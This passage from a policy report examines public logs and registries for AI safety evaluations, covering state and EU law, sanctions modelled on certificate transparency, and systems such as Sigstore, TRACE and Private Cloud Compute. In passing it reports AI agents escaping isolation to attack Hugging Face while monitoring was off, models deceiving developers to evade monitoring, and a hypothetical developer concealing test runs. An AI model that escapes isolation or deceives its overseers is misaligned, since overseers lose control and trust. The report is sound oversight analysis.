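| White House accord | None | No | Only to embarrass a company that breaks its word |

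The EU has the strongest powers of the five. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. The act doesn't mention a public log, but a later version of the EU code could include one. Developers that sign the code have to show that they follow it. Unlike a CA that Google removes, a developer could challenge the Commission's decision in court, which makes the process fairer but slower.

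SB 53 doesn't let California block a model. Only the attorney general can sue for its penalties, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they complied. A log would preserve such statements as evidence. If Alder's head of testing signed a count of one hacking run when there had been ten, the attorney general might have a case. Alder could reply that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which the law accepts as a defence.

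The penalty would depend partly on how a court counted violations. If it agreed with the Midas Project that OpenAI should have published 12 risk ratings for three models, the maximum would be $3 million at one violation per model, or $12 million at one per rating. Even $12 million is small for a large developer.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the developer may forbid the auditor to copy it or take notes. A log would let the auditor check that material against hashes the developer published earlier. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)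 notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable audit requirement.

SB 315 also comes closer than SB 53 to making filing a condition of doing business. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate one of these models in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of developers that have filed. The statement must include mostly names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not a list of models. A developer that doesn't file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers.

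The state's emergency management agency could perhaps argue that it can require the statement to include the address of a developer's log and the log's latest signed tree head, because SB 315 says the statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency". A court might decide that the phrase covers only the kinds of details on the law's own list. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments in machine-readable form, which would make the summaries easy to copy into a log.

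New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that developers must file a similar statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a model in the state. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives the same penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing. The legislature originally set the main penalties ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

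New York may still be the most promising state for a logging rule, because a new office within the department can issue regulations, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Developers would probably dispute whether that authority extends to a public log.

All three states also require developers to report serious incidents, but they define these narrowly. In California and Illinois, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe that harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion into Hugging Face may not have qualified. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, so a public log of near misses would add information that the laws don't make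 public.

California passed two more laws in September 2026 that deal with auditors instead of models. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert organisations that can assess AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one. But if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Developers would have a reason to keep a log if the recognised standards included checking it.

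AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Under an earlier version, auditors would have had to enrol before carrying out audits that state law requires, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. If the final law works the same way, it won't affect frontier developers much until California requires such audits. Log operators could already use the register to decide which auditors' signatures to accept. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws lay the groundwork for later audit requirements.

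Courts can't enforce the White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Congress could replace the state rules with a national logging requirement, or with something weaker. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and both California and Illinois can let developers meet some or all of their state duties by following an equivalent federal standard.

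### A ladder of sanctions

Browser vendors often started by demanding more information from a certificate authority (CA) and only later restricted what it could sell. Regulators could take a similar approach with AI developers, though fines would fit it poorly.

| Step | What browser vendors did | What an AI developer would face |
|---|---|---|
| 1. More logging | Google made Symantec log all its new certificates | It has to log every run of its required tests, including practice runs |
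| 2. Closer supervision | Symantec had to issue certificates through an independent partner | A tester chosen by the regulator runs the tests and logs the results directly |
| 3. No new models | Chrome rejected new Entrust certificates but accepted old ones | Clouds and business customers refuse any model first logged after a cut-off date |
| 4. Full withdrawal | Browsers rejected all DigiNotar certificates | They also stop using its existing models |

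Suppose the regulator finds out about Alder's nine hidden hacking runs. Alder then has to log every run for the next year, and its computing provider gives the regulator a total to check against the log. If the two don't match, Rowan takes over the required tests at Alder's expense. If Alder then gives Rowan a weaker model than the one it plans to release, customers may keep Heron 1 but can't adopt Heron 2.

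The cut-off in the third step should depend on the log's timestamp, because Alder could backdate its own records as WoSign did. Other organisations would have to witness or operate the log. Approvals could also expire sooner for a developer under supervision, much as Google at first planned to shorten the life of Symantec's certificates.

In the United States, the second and third steps would mostly need new legislation. A state attorney general could ask for extra logging or an outside tester when settling a case, but the developer might not agree. The EU can already restrict a model, though that power wasn't designed to operate through a log.

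Software should handle only the simplest refusals. If a model has no deployment record, a cloud provider can refuse to run it without a hearing, just as Chrome refuses a certificate that lacks SCTs. Imposing heavier sanctions on a developer requires evidence, a chance to reply and someone who can be held responsible for the decision. Automatic refusal also needs a trial period in which cloud providers issue warnings but still run the models. Errors in how Chrome handled retired logs broke some websites, and a similar bug could cut off a model that a hospital relies on.

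### When customers have few alternatives

Switching to another AI model is harder than replacing a Symantec certificate. A company that switches from Heron 1 to a competitor's model may have to rewrite instructions, repeat its own tests and explain to customers why the product now behaves differently.

A CA can issue another million certificates at very little cost, but an AI company needs more chips to serve more customers. If regulators suddenly withdrew a leading model, rivals might not have the capacity to take on all its users, and they might raise their prices. The largest developers would therefore probably get the longest deadlines, as Symantec did.

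Letting customers keep old models would reduce the disruption, but it isn't always safe. Most Entrust certificates were fine even though the company had been careless, so browsers could wait for them to expire. Alder's violation was a missing biology test for Heron 1 itself, so blocking Heron 2 would punish Alder but leave the untested model in use. The regulator should first require the missing test, and restrict Heron 1 if the result is bad or Alder refuses.

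A ban on new versions could also block safety fixes. If someone found a way around Heron 1's safeguards in June, Alder might need to release changed weights immediately. The ban would need an exception for safety fixes, and an outside tester would have to confirm that a supposed fix didn't also make the model much more capable.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer under sanctions could still use a new model internally, where it might do damage, as OpenAI's prototype did. Customers and app stores couldn't refuse the model because they would never handle it.

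The state laws partly cover this. SB 53 and SB 315 both require large developers to send officials summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and depend on the developer's own account. SB 315's filing rule also applies while a model is still in development, but a developer can meet it by filing only its names and addresses.

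A company that rents computers to the developer could cut it off if the law required it. If the developer has its own data centres, only a regulator with the power to inspect them and order a halt could stop it. The ladder's first two steps are more useful here than the third, because a supervisor inside the company can see a model that no outside gatekeeper will receive.

### Open weights and developers abroad

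Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Customers can then check the hash themselves, but refusing an unlogged model works only until its weights are first released. After that, the developer can't withdraw the copies people already have, and someone who wants to use the model for crime won't check a log first.

People also modify open models, and every modification produces a new hash. Requiring a full set of log entries for each modified version would burden thousands of hobbyists and researchers. The rules could instead let minor variants refer to the original's entries and require new tests only for substantial changes. Large businesses and cloud platforms would still have to comply, which would limit the commercial use of unlogged models but not their private use.

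Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three American states' laws cover any developer whose models people there can use, which means practically every major developer in the world. But it would be harder to collect a fine from a company with no office or bank account in the United States.

A duty on customers has an advantage over a fine when the developer is in another country. Illinois can't easily punish a foreign developer, but it could punish a local bank for using that developer's unlogged model. Browsers could likewise refuse WoSign's certificates without any authority over the company, which was in China. A government could abuse a duty on customers to shut out foreign competitors, so the conditions should be the same for everyone and simple enough for an excluded developer to check.

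## Existing proposals and systems for AI logs and registries

iPhones already send certain AI requests only to servers whose software is in a public log, but no American or EU law yet requires cloud platforms to reject AI models that aren't logged. Engineers and policy researchers have built or proposed several other systems that resemble parts of an AI safety log. These can be compared by what goes into the log, what makes it complete, who reads it, what stays hidden from those readers, and who acts if an entry is missing.

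### Phones that check a log before sending data

Apple's AI features run partly on the user's device and partly on servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute. A server has to decrypt a request before a large model can answer it, so a careless or dishonest operator could keep a copy. Apple promises that the servers delete the data after each answer and that even its own staff can't see it. With most cloud services, outsiders have no way to check such a promise. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a check that the phone makes before it sends anything:

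1. Apple finishes a new version of the server software and enters hashes of all its code in a public, append-only log.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware allows only code that Apple has signed. The hardware hashes that code and can sign an attestation of what the server is running.
3. A user makes a request that is too demanding for the phone. The phone asks for help, and Apple's system offers it a small group of servers.
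4. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares the hashes in its attestation with the versions in the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.

If an Apple employee installed a version of the server software that secretly saved users' requests, phones would send that server nothing unless Apple had also logged the version. Logging it would give outside researchers a chance to find the change. Unlogged software is useless to whoever installs it, so the log is complete for the same reason that certificate logs are.

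In Certificate Transparency, browser vendors and CAs are mostly different companies, but Apple writes the server software, publishes the log and makes the phones that check it. Apple could weaken the check with a phone update. Researchers might notice, since they can examine phones too, but no independent company could refuse the update on users' behalf.

Apple promises to publish each version of the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if a relevant update comes out first. Phones may therefore trust a version for up to 90 days before outsiders can examine it. The logged hash at least prevents Apple from passing off a cleaned-up version as the one it logged.

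According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can list the logged versions, check the log's consistency, download the software and run it on a simulated server. Apple has also published the source code of some key components. It pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and up to $100,000 to someone who gets a server to run code that isn't in its attestation. Bounties are another way to pay people to check a log, but they work better for finding flaws in published software than for finding missing evaluations, which outsiders can't discover by experimenting on their own computers.

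The check depends on hardware that a phone can't inspect. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, and a third-party observer monitors the checks when servers reach the data centre. Apple evidently still saw a need for auditors alongside a public log, and its *SOC 3* (2026) contains a report by Ernst & Young on the company's controls over the system that prepares the servers.

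Until recently the system used only Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) announced that Apple was expanding it to Google's data centres. Google Cloud says the expansion uses security features from Intel, NVIDIA and Google, along with open-source software for the host machines. This suggests a similar check could work on the kinds of chips many AI developers use.

Google has a comparable service, Private AI Compute. For the first release, Google relied on an outside auditor to validate the design and said it would later add more ways for outsiders to verify the system. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent at least 85 person-days reviewing the service, including the cryptography of a component called T-Log.

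Apple's log identifies software, but it doesn't record how anyone tested the model that the software runs. If Apple deployed a badly tested model on servers whose software was properly logged, every phone would still accept those servers.

### Signing model files

People who download a model need to know that nobody has tampered with it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced that Sigstore, a free set of tools and services for signing software, can now sign models too.

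Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how a developer can sign a model. If Alder wanted to publish Heron 1's weights, its training system would first prove its identity to Sigstore and receive a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The system would then hash the model's files, sign the result, and store the signature and certificate in a public log. Alder would publish the model with the certificate and an inclusion proof, so anyone could confirm that the files were unchanged and that Alder's system had signed them.

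Alder could also search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't recognise, much as a domain owner can search for unfamiliar certificates, because it knows which models it meant to sign. Companies are meant to use Sigstore's log this way to catch an insider who releases a model as if the company had approved it.

But nothing ensures that this log is complete. Sigstore recommends signing every model by default, and sites that host models can display the result of checking the signature, but people can still download and run unsigned models. Even a signed model may not be in the log, because Maruseac and colleagues also support signing with ordinary key pairs and with certificates that a developer issues to itself. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users check those signatures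 against a certificate from NVIDIA, without using a log.

A valid signature shows only that the files haven't changed since they were signed. Google (2025) notes that users can trust a signed model only if nobody compromised its training system. Alder's signature on the unapproved weights d09b would also have been valid. Somebody would need a record of the approval, as well as the signature, to notice that these weights weren't the approved ones.

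The signing format has room for such records, though including them is only an idea for now. The project's documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, mentions a field that might later hold information from a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses and test results. Alder could then sign its test results together with the exact files they describe.

### Records of how a model was made and run

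Other projects try to record more of a model's history. The most general is an IETF architecture called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). A company signs a statement about a product and submits it to a service, which adds the statement to an append-only ledger and returns a receipt. The statement could be about an evaluation or a list of software components. SCITT doesn't specify which statements a company has to make, who will read them or what happens if the company doesn't make them.

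*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) applies similar ideas to the whole life of a model. The three Intel researchers wanted to detect, for example, a contractor that skips part of a model's training to save money. Their software runs alongside each stage of the work and hashes its inputs and outputs, such as datasets and weights. Protected hardware signs a record of the stage. Each record includes the hashes of the records behind its inputs, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to the original data. The records go into a Merkle-tree log built from Sigstore's software, while the data and weights can stay confidential.

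They tested a prototype by further training small language models, including two with about two billion parameters. The prototype added less than 8% to training time in what they call preliminary tests. In 2025 it was still hard to extend the security hardware's protection to graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models. This may be getting easier, since Apple's expansion to Google's data centres relies on NVIDIA processors with built-in protection.

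Atlas would cover evaluations run inside the system, but a developer could run its embarrassing ones elsewhere and leave no record. Spoczynski and colleagues also assume that whoever operates the log is honest, and they expect some developers to operate it themselves, so an AI safety log run this way would need outside witnesses.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) records what an AI agent does after deployment. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), a TRACE record links the software an agent ran, the policies that applied to it, the sensitivity of its data and the tools it used. Protected hardware attests to the record, and the specification uses SCITT to anchor it in a ledger. A company could show the record to a customer or auditor, but the specification can't require anyone to request it.

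OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of hardware-based security, developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, agreed to govern the specification independently of any vendor. That should make it harder for OPAQUE to write the rules in its own favour, but the company will still benefit if customers start to demand such records. The TRACE library had almost 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number doesn't measure how many organisations use it.

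*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a prototype for people who run AI agents on their own computers. The prototype records each agent's actions in a Merkle tree like those in CT. The agents can't rewrite the log, but somebody with full control of the computer can. This weakness matters less for a private user, who is also the log's main reader, than it would for an AI company.

### Registers of systems and models

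Reilly's draft specification comes closer to an AI safety log because it records evaluations. It is meant for any organisation that uses AI. The organisation creates a record for each system it deploys and adds another whenever it evaluates, changes, suspends or withdraws the system, or when an incident occurs. An evaluation record includes the outcome and a hash of the full report. The organisation publishes some fields, such as the system's purpose and how closely people supervise it. It can hide others behind cryptographic commitments and reveal them to particular readers.

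The register is a hash chain, so outsiders need copies of its heads. The draft requires a signed head at least once a day, and another immediately after any incident or suspension. The operator must give these heads to an outside timestamping service and an independent archive. Software must not report a record as verified unless it can confirm the outside timestamp.

The draft has no separate record for an approval. When a system moves from testing to full use, the company changes a status field, but it doesn't have to state who made the decision or which evaluations that person had seen. A log based on this draft would need a new record type for approvals. The draft also focuses on deployed systems, so it is poorly suited to models still in training.

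Under Reilly's draft, laws, contracts and company policy determine what an organisation has to register. The draft's main protection against omissions is the signed statement of coverage, which has no enforcer of its own.

McKernon and colleagues proposed national model registries in 2024. The government would have strong powers to make developers register, but the public would see hardly any of the information. A developer would report a model's size, its training data and computing power, its security measures and any evaluation results. It would also list the warning signs it monitors after release and how it will respond to them. Developers would review their entries twice a year.

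Only approved officials could read these entries. The public could look up whether a model was registered, much as Americans can check whether a medicine is approved without seeing the confidential trial data. McKernon and colleagues worry that evaluation results could help criminals misuse a model, and that details of its size and computing power could help rivals and encourage a race. They add that a confidential registry would be quicker to set up and would meet less resistance from AI companies.

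The proposal also lists reduced public scrutiny as an advantage, but for an AI safety log it would be a serious weakness. If officials accepted an entry with a missing biology test, nobody else could point out the omission. Outsiders also couldn't detect later changes, because the proposal describes a database that developers update rather than an append-only log. The government could fix part of this with little effort by publishing a signed tree head every day. This would reveal none of the contents, but would let an auditor or court check later that an entry was unchanged.

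The registry, like any rule tied to public release, would not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. McKernon and colleagues also mention that New York, Amsterdam and Helsinki keep lists of algorithms that their city governments use, and that China has a national registry of models.

### Recording the evaluation itself

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, suggested three steps that deal more directly with safety tests. Outsiders currently can't confirm that a developer released the same model it tested, or that a published transcript is complete.

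First, the developer would publish a hash for every version it deploys, as part of the model's name. It would also make the model always produce the same output from the same input, so that somebody with access could repeat a test exactly. Second, it would run the tests for its system card inside protected hardware, which would produce a signed record with complete transcripts. Third, it would place a copy of the model in escrow and commit to a schedule for releasing it. For example, it could release the model once openly available models already exceed it on every danger the developer tracks. Anyone could then compare the released model with the original hash and check the transcripts.

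The second step would make false scores much harder to log, because Alder couldn't change a result after the hardware had signed the transcript. But Alder could rehearse on ordinary computers first, so it would still have to register the test in advance and count its practice runs.

Escrow would eventually help outsiders check the results, but perhaps years after the model had done any harm. A developer may also be reluctant to promise to give its model away. Tang mentions zero-knowledge proofs as a partial substitute. Such a proof could show, without revealing the model's weights, that the hashed model produced a particular answer. The three steps don't involve anyone who could punish a developer for ignoring them.

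### How the systems compare

| System | What it logs | What makes it complete | Who reads it | What stays hidden | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Hashes of server software | Phones refuse unlogged software | Security researchers | Users' requests, and new software for up to 90 days | Apple's devices |
| Sigstore model signing | Signatures on model files | Nothing | Model owners, hosting sites and users | Training and tests | Anyone who chooses to check |
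| SCITT | Signed statements on any subject | Depends on who adopts it | Depends on who adopts it | Depends on who adopts it | Depends on who adopts it |
| Atlas | Each stage in making a model | Hardware records work done inside the system | Users and auditors | Data and weights | Anyone who chooses to check |
| Reilly's register | Deployed systems, evaluations and incidents | A signed statement of coverage | The public, with more detail for chosen readers | Most details | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
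| TRACE | An agent's software, policies and tools | Hardware records work done inside the system | Customers and auditors | Data in the protected hardware | Customers, if they demand records |
| Model registry of McKernon and colleagues | Descriptions of models and evaluation results | Fines, and a rule that businesses use only registered models | Officials | Everything except whether a model is registered | The government |
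| Tang's proposal | Model hashes and test transcripts | Hardware records the chosen run | Anyone, once the model is released | The weights, until release | Nobody |

None of these eight proposals and systems combines a log of both safety evaluations and approvals with public access and someone who has the power to enforce it. The public can read Private Cloud Compute's log, and enforcement is automatic, but the log covers software. The proposed registry would contain evaluation results and have an enforcer, but the public would have almost no access. None of the eight records who approved a frontier model and on what evidence.

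These are prominent examples, not the result of a systematic search, so a log that does all of this may exist. Some companies may also keep internal logs they have never described in public.

### Can a record of origin show that a model is safe?

Five of the eight proposals and systems mainly establish where a model or its software came from, or what happened when it ran. A model can be dangerous even if these records are complete and accurate.

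*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains why the technology has this limit. Trusted computing, which includes the protected hardware in several of these systems, can show that a certain program produced a certain output from a certain input. It can show that the program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is right. Likewise, the hardware could prove that a model solved 42 of the 100 tasks in an AI test, even if the tasks were far too easy.

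Reilly predicts that the draft's most likely failure will be readers taking a verified register as proof that a company manages its AI well, not a problem with the cryptography. Reilly therefore advises software makers not to describe a verified record as "compliant", "approved" or "safe". The same confusion could easily arise with NVIDIA's catalogue, where models carry a "Signed" badge. The badge is accurate, but a hurried customer could mistake it for a mark of quality.

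OPAQUE replies that written policies have the same problem. After the attack on Hugging Face, it argued that a company's policies and its settings for isolating agents don't prove which controls stayed on or what the agents did. This is a fair point about that case, because somebody who read a signed list of active controls in time might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring system was inactive.

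But the agents also escaped their isolation, and a record could have shown that the approved software and policies were in place throughout the attack. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, believes that widespread use of TRACE would let people limit what agents do and prove afterwards what the agents did. The claim about proof is more plausible than the claim about limits, and even then only for actions that the system records.

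Reilly makes a more modest case for record-keeping. The draft is meant only to establish what a company claimed and when, leaving people to judge whether the claim is true and the system is safe. Customers want more than that, but a safety test is of little use to them if they can't tell whether it applies to the model they are using. Alder's customers would need hardware evidence that the server is running weights 7c1e, and a separate record showing that someone competent tested those weights and found the results good enough.
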